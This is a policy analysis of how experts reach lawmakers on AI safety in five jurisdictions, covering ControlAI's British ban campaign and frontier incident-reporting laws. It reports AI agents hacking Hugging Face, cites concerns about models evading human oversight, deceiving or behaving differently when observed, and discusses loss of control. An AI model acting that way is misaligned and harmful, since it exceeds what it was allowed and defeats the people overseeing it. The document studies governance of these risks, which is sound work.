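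Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, led a debate on an international moratorium and thanked the group for its support. He cited the Warnock committee on embryo research as an example of rules that came before the technology, since it set its 14-day limit when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Peers took the danger seriously but disagreed about the remedy, according to the transcript, also on Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford supported a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones called it desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought nobody could enforce it. Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress such research.

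Ministers did not change course. On 26 January Baroness Lloyd had told peers that people still disputed the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could build it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 3 February Lord Leong said the government would legislate where necessary, but carefully (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). In July ministers were preparing a bill on "regulation for growth" and still relied on the institute for advice about frontier models (Lords transcript, Westminster Brief).

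The campaign's supporters then tried to amend a government bill on cybersecurity. On 18 March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a new clause, NC12, that ControlAI had helped to draft. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered the clause by early May.

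NC12 was a shrewd choice because it dealt with a subject already before Parliament, and because an MP who doubts that superintelligence is possible could still want emergency powers to shut down a data centre. ControlAI describes these as "last resort" powers on its UK page.

Sobel's next proposal was much more ambitious. On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted and published the day before, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligent AI, and create powers to monitor and restrict work that could lead to it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, offenders could face large fines or prison, and the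 government would have to seek a global ban.

The bill defines a superintelligent system partly by its ability to neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible for national security. A company could hardly test for that safely, which is presumably why the bill also covers earlier stages of development. Those provisions would matter most because regulators would have to apply them to real models and training projects.

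On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The request went much further than the original statement, yet about three quarters as many parliamentarians backed it as had signed the statement by May. Much of the coalition was apparently willing to move from supporting regulation to supporting prohibition.

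The government refused to back the bill, saying it was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The bill's next debate was scheduled for 13 November, but without ministers' support it had little chance of passing. Burnham's four principles of 30 November did not include a ban.

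### How much of this did the briefings cause?

Members of Torchbearer Community, a network that some ControlAI staff helped to found and that collaborates with the group, wrote the favourable assessment, and ControlAI commented on a draft. To their credit, the writers disclose all of this and invite criticism, but they also chose the eight campaigns for comparison and took much of their data from ControlAI. They conclude that more funding for the group would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, which goes well beyond what a count of signatures can show.

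Events also helped. Fairfax built the January debate around a warning by the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control, and Hunt quoted a new essay by Anthropic's chief executive. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The incident could well explain part of the support for the September letter, but it can't explain the 125 signatures, which ControlAI had more than two months before the hack was disclosed. Sobel cited the incident as a warning in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the British and American bills to growing fears of AI escaping control.

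The briefings may have mattered most combined with the incident. Lawmakers who already understood the argument could respond within weeks, and ControlAI had a text ready for them. This explanation is plausible, but any campaign would offer it after a lucky piece of news. ControlAI was also not the only group at work. PauseAI, which also campaigns for a halt to frontier development, helped prepare a Commons debate on AI safety, and the transcript is on Westminster Brief.

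Burnham's later actions are just as hard to attribute. The September letter asked the prime minister to use the G20 presidency, and in November Burnham promised to start an international conversation at the G20. But Burnham credited the AI Security Institute, other leaders and AI companies. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, though the assessment counted meetings from before Burnham took over.

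ControlAI could test its influence at little expense by choosing at random which lawmakers to approach first in the next country where it campaigns. It could then compare their speeches and written questions with those of lawmakers it had not yet approached. It would learn more from this than from another comparison with climate campaigns.

### Who meets the ministers?

The same assessment counts ministers' meetings about AI, using government disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. AI companies and other supporters of the industry had at least 530, including 314 at the department then responsible for technology. ControlAI had about one, and none at that department. Industry outnumbered everyone else in the department's meetings by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 that everyone outside the industry had combined.

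lgonza acknowledges that the contrast with ControlAI is not like for like. The companies concentrated on ministers, while ControlAI concentrated on MPs and peers without government posts, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. The companies may have briefed hundreds of them too. A meeting also doesn't show influence, and ministers have ordinary reasons to see large employers, such as a planned data centre.

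The ratio of 8.7 to 1 is more informative because it compares different visitors to the same ministers. It is also close to the pattern in senior Commission officials' recorded meetings in Brussels. But it leaves out the AI Security Institute, whose specialists work inside the government and can advise ministers without being listed as outside visitors.

For AI safety campaigners in Britain, the count shows a weakness in relying on MPs and peers. A coalition of 125 lawmakers could not make ministers accept a bill, but it could make it politically harder for them to do nothing, which may be the most that a campaign outside government can expect.

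### Do extinction briefings crowd out other concerns?

ControlAI argues that lawmakers won't spend money or political capital on preventing superintelligence unless they understand what is at stake. Its staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the risk. According to the assessment, when the campaign began, US congressman Ted Lieu was the only serving legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. If the danger is real, even a small chance of it justifies a few hours of parliamentary time, and nobody else was asking lawmakers for that time.

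Critics answer that parliamentary time is short and that a dramatic danger takes up too much of it. Deborah Raji made this objection to the fellowships in Washington, and some peers share it. In February Lord Ranger, a Conservative, told the Lords that most experts expected human-level AI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and that small British AI companies needed help now (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Those dates already look too late, given how fast AI has advanced since.

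Baroness Kidron made a stronger case in Fairfax's debate. She feared that Britain would come to depend on a few foreign companies long before any dramatic accident, and that the state could neither inspect their systems nor stop using them. She mentioned a £240 million defence contract with the American firm Palantir. Baroness Bennett, a Green, also spoke in the debate. She doubted the excitement about human-level AI and talked about power cuts and damaged undersea cables instead.

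These speeches are also evidence against the crowding-out argument. ControlAI had helped bring about the debate, but Kidron and Bennett used it to raise their own concerns, and Baroness Foster used it to talk about chatbots in children's toys. Other subjects still reach Parliament through other channels. In a June debate on a general AI bill, Lord McNally mentioned briefings from the technology sector, the creative industries and churches, according to Parallel Parliament. During the campaign, the Joint Committee on Human Rights also completed an inquiry into matters such as discrimination and privacy.

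A briefing's choice of remedy is probably riskier than its choice of subject. MPs who use their limited influence to push for a ban that ministers have rejected may have less left for a measure that could pass. But the proposed ban may also make a narrower law look moderate, and the government said it was exploring such a law. In Hunt's debate, Tarassenko, who opposed a moratorium, asked the government to consult on a legal duty for companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute. Kidron also wanted the institute to have more power and independence. A briefing that ended with Tarassenko's request could appeal both to lawmakers who fear extinction and to those who are tired of hearing about it.

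## Which channel suits which proposal in each place?

A legal duty on frontier AI developers to report serious incidents is a useful proposal for comparing the five places. It is law in the EU and in two American states, and Congress and the British Parliament are discussing it. The German and French parliaments have largely left it to the EU.

Incident reporting is much older than frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how American aviation staff can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator. Similar systems collect reports of bad reactions to vaccines and of cyberattacks. Anyone who designs one has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to send it and who may read it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine safety-critical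 industries, also covers whether near misses should count and what the authorities should do after receiving a report.

These details mattered a great deal in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

### California and New York

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The governor's working group then recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and Senator Wiener put both into SB 53. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, and sponsors often help write the bills they back. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for members, names three sponsors: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic supported the bill, while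 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

Wiener narrowed the definition of an incident to reduce opposition. In the final law, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

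The Hugging Face hack injured nobody, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said it fell below the reporting threshold. A concession made in September 2025 had probably left the state without a right to a report on the best-known AI incident of the following year. Experts had little time to object to the concession, because the amended bill was dated 5 September and the committee hearing was on the 11th. The analysis warned that some groups might not have updated their positions. A phone call to Wiener's office about the definition that week could have achieved more than months of general campaigning.

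In New York, the idea came from a legislator, Alex Bores, who has a background in computer science. He set out to revive parts of SB 1047 (Government Technology, *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*). He argued that the state had already solved a similar problem in cybersecurity with minimum standards and disclosure (Bores, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*). His bill, the RAISE Act, kept the 72-hour deadline, which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* compares to the rules on reporting data breaches. Encode campaigned for this bill too. When the EU published its code of practice, Bores and his Senate co-sponsor cited it as evidence that their rules were practical (New York State Senate, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*).

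Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores and Hochul agreed to use much of California's wording but keep some of New York's provisions. The final law keeps the shorter deadline, and reports will go to the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks to report cyberattacks within 72 hours.

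But Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, finds that New York defines an incident the same way California does. New York will hear about the same few events sooner than California, and a repeat of the Hugging Face hack would probably not be one of them.

### Three bills in Congress

Nathaniel Moran's federal bill covers far more. Under the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), developers would have seven days to report attempts to evade human oversight, serious thefts of model weights, and the discovery that a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. They would also have to report incidents that only luck had prevented. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models to cover, after consulting developers, academics and security specialists. So even if Congress had passed the bill on the day Moran introduced it, officials could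 still have been making that decision when OpenAI made its disclosure.

The bill offers companies a good deal of secrecy in return. The public could not obtain the reports, and no government could use them to regulate the developer or to punish it for the incident itself. Failing to report could cost $2 million a day. If a danger was imminent or continuing, Commerce would have to inform four party leaders and six committee chairs in Congress within 48 hours. The bill would therefore have forced OpenAI to be transparent, as Irwin says, with the government but not necessarily with the public.

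Two advocacy groups, The Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, endorsed the bill in a statement from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Mark Beall, the network's president, praised the bill for informing the government without telling companies how to innovate, which is a good argument to make to Republican offices.

On 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, two more bills with a reporting duty appeared. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act, which combines incident reports with independent audits. None of the three bills, including Moran's first, has become law, and all expire with the current Congress in early January.

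### Brussels, Berlin and Paris

The European Commission's 2021 proposal required companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, much as EU law does for products such as medical devices. In December 2023 negotiators extended the duty to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who must report "without undue delay". This partly supports Campbell and Pedersen's emphasis on the executive, since officials supplied the legal tool, but lawmakers and governments later applied it to frontier models.

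The independent experts who led the Code of Practice then helped to set deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer that follows the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category makes the code more useful than California's law for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about that incident, although the exemption for testing makes it debatable whether it had to. The EU still doesn't require an independent investigation after a report, which GovAI notes as a weakness.

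German lawmakers have little left to decide on this subject beyond adapting national law to the AI Act. Hausding reports that the Greens' autumn motion calls in its title for effective limits on the risks of powerful AI systems. But ministers would have to go to Brussels to seek any new duty for frontier developers.

French deputies and senators also appear to have left incident reporting to the EU. Arthur Grimonpont's request to OPECST that Europe enforce the AI Act was probably more useful than a call for a French reporting law, which might duplicate the European one.

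### Westminster

In Britain, the case for incident reporting started with a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In a 2024 report, it called the lack of such a system a concerning gap in the government's plans. It cited more than 10,000 AI safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014, and addressed its practical advice to the technology department. The department was the obvious audience because ministers control most legislation in Britain, but the report did not lead to a law.

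Parliament became more active after the Hugging Face hack. In a House of Commons letter of 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for AI which reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave mandatory incident reporting its own section in *Guardrails for growth*, and twelve days after publication the prime minister named rapid reporting as one of his four principles. Britain still has no general reporting duty for frontier developers.

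Extending the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to make developers report attacks by their models would probably be quicker than waiting for an AI bill. This could be done by amendment or through later regulations. As introduced, the bill would require data centres and essential services to give notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. It mainly protects the victims of attacks, so it would not clearly cover a developer whose model attacks somebody else. Byrne's committee has said it will compare the bill's protections with the evidence it hears, including evidence on incident reporting.

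| Place | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | In force from January 2027 |
| US Congress, Moran's bill | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | 7 days, or less if the danger is imminent | Not passed |
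| EU, including Germany and France | Developers of systemic-risk models, normally those above 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Britain | No general duty on frontier developers | None | Committee report and prime minister's principle |

### What a reporting duty needs

A lawmaker can understand an incident-reporting duty in one short meeting, and a wide range of politicians can support it, so it suits a briefing or a public hearing. Defining an incident is harder and needs someone with technical knowledge who is in regular contact with the drafters. In Washington that could be a fellow or a committee aide. In London it would be an official, perhaps with advice from the AI Security Institute. In Brussels it was the experts who led the drafting of the code.

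Public alarm helps to pass a law that makes companies report incidents, but the reports themselves need to be secret, because companies will report more openly if rivals and attackers can't read them. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain California's incident reports through a public records request. The state may share them with legislators, possibly after removing what a company calls a trade secret. Lawmakers elsewhere would need a similar arrangement. In Britain, a committee of MPs and peers already sees secret intelligence, and it would be a safer place than a televised hearing to discuss a weakness that nobody has fixed.

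### A testing standard

A technical standard might specify how to test whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being observed. Few legislators could judge such a standard, so legislatures should vote on who writes the tests, how much money the testers get and when they must report, and leave the tests themselves to specialists.

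The best channels for this work are therefore advisory bodies and government postings. In the EU, experts can join the scientific panel, advise on the code or sit on a standards committee. In Britain they can work for the AI Security Institute, and in France for one of the four bodies that make up INESIA. Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute is still new enough to influence. In October the AfD asked the government what exactly it would do, according to the Bundestag's *AfD will Details zum AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026). In the US, the federal standards agency NIST can develop tests, and Congress can decide whether to make them mandatory.

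Public attention helps much less here. In 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models and treated accredited standards and common auditing methods as an immediate priority, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. A committee can start such work but can't carry it out. Cross-party support matters mainly at the start, to protect the testers' budget and independence when ministers later change.

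This route risks favoring companies, because they have the most specialists to send. If nobody outside the field reads a standard, it could end up requiring only what every leading developer already does. Occasional public hearings where the testers explain what they decided not to require would make that harder.

### A ban

Technical experts can explain why people might lose control of a superintelligent system and how a regulator could detect its development. But elected politicians have to decide whether to ban superintelligence and give up its possible benefits, and they will want to know that voters support them.

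The ban therefore needs publicity and a large coalition, both of which ControlAI has sought in Britain. An advisory council is a poor place to start, because members from industry and several parties are likely to drop the most controversial proposal first. Secret advice would also be a handicap, because a government that restricted a whole industry on evidence it refused to publish would struggle to keep public consent.

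Heads of government matter more for a ban than for the other two proposals, since a ban in one country could move the work to another. In France, the natural person to approach is the president, who conducts foreign policy. In Germany, a party would probably have to adopt the idea in its programme before a coalition could negotiate over it, so the party foundations could plausibly play a role. In the US, a single member of Congress can introduce a ban at once, but there is not yet a majority to pass it.

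The EU has a more specific route through the AI Act, which already prohibits certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring. The Commission has to review the list of prohibitions every year, and campaigners could ask it to propose an addition, which governments and the European Parliament would then have to agree to. This would be slow, but it wouldn't require a new kind of law.

People campaigning for a ban also have to define it in terms a regulator can test, so they need the same specialists that the testing standard requires.

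### The channels compared

In the table below, "AI" means that at least one case from AI policy supports the judgement. "Theory" means that the judgement rests only on general accounts of how a country produces policy ideas. The second word rates the evidence. Judgements based on AI cases are rated "moderate" at most, because nobody has compared the channels in a trial.

| | Think tanks | Secondments and fellowships | Party foundations | Advisory councils | Parliamentary committees |
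|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Good for getting a draft to aides (AI, moderate) | Good for fast, regular advice (AI, moderate) | No real equivalent (theory, strong) | Good when a governor wants the advice; untested in Congress (AI, moderate) | Good if the chair is interested (AI, moderate) |
| Britain | Good for early ideas, slow to get results (AI, weak) | Good for reaching ministers, poor for MPs (AI, moderate) | No real equivalent (theory, strong) | Good with a respected chair (theory, moderate) | Good for speed and publicity, but no power to pass laws (AI, moderate) |
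| Germany | Useful if several parties trust the institute (theory, weak) | Probably minor (theory, weak) | Promising for long-term ideas and party programmes (theory, weak) | Good for agreement, too slow for technical detail (AI, moderate) | Late for bills, better for discussions before a bill (AI, moderate) |
| France | Useful for access to hearings (AI, weak) | Probably best through a state research body (theory, weak) | Probably minor (theory, weak) | Best when the president or prime minister appoints them (AI, moderate) | Open to experts, but rarely decisive (AI, moderate) |
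| EU | Useful at every stage, though companies outnumber them (AI, moderate) | Useful for enforcement, mainly for public employees (AI, weak) | Probably minor (theory, weak) | Best for codes and enforcement (AI, moderate) | Good while the rapporteur is drafting (AI, moderate) |

The German row looks weaker than it should because the table has no column for technology assessment, the route by which AI and biological weapons reached the research committee.

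The channels can also be combined. California's reporting duty needed a vetoed bill, an expert panel, three advocacy groups and a senator willing to try again. The evidence doesn't show whether any one of these deserves most of the credit.

### What a crisis changes

The Hugging Face hack sped up work on AI safety in nearly every place. Members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills within days, and lawmakers or expert bodies in London, Brussels and Berlin took up AI safety within four months. Before the hack, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had argued for incident reports in Britain for two years without a comparable response.

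The hack mostly helped people who already had a draft bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act as the core of an earlier, broader bill, without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The Act's sponsors could hardly have negotiated a detailed bill from scratch in the few days after OpenAI's disclosure. An expert who wants to use the next crisis should therefore finish a draft and agree on it with a member of each party before the crisis happens.

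Having a drafted bill was not enough to attract cosponsors. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor of the bill that came before the hack, while LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats. The incident may have made it easier for members to sign on, or Obernolte and Trahan may have worked harder to find allies. According to Irwin, Moran has since said he is looking at another bill, floated by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, that combines parts of Moran's two proposals.

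A crisis can also mislead lawmakers about what to require. After a break-in by AI agents, they may write a law about break-ins and forget biological weapons or stolen model weights. Moran's near-miss clause sensibly guards against this, though companies could reasonably object that they can't report every accident avoided by luck.

People also have to hear about an incident before it can change anything. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent ones from researchers, government testers, the companies that were attacked and the AI firms. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires California's emergency office to publish its first annual summary in 2027, using only anonymized, aggregate information. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the summary could be almost empty, and lawmakers might then mistake a gap in the law for evidence that the models are safe.

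### New governments and higher laws

Elections can close a channel faster than experts can build one. The party linked to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation lost all its Bundestag seats in 2025, and a researcher who had relied on the foundation would have had to start again. In Washington, the Democratic majorities will change who runs the committees in January. A fellowship programme or think tank with contacts in both parties can survive this much better than one that depends on a single committee chair. France elects a president in April 2027, and since Emmanuel Macron can't stand again, a commission that reports to him now may soon lose its most important reader.

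A new leader can also open a channel. Burnham's principles went further than British ministers had a few months earlier, so experts have a reason to approach officials again with detailed proposals, even for ideas the officials rejected before.

EU law has a more lasting effect than an election. As long as the AI Act governs frontier developers' duties, the German and French parliaments are mainly useful for decisions on testing budgets, whistleblower protection beyond the EU minimum, and national security, which the treaties leave to member states. British lawmakers have had more freedom since Brexit, but so far they have used it mainly to ask ministers for a law.

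American states could soon be in a similar position. The FRONTIER Act would create a national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, and would override state laws on those subjects. The California and New York statutes let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, but only if it is at least roughly as strict. A federal override would remove that condition. Experts who helped write the state laws would then have to defend their work in Congress, where they may know nobody, against companies that have been lobbying there for years.
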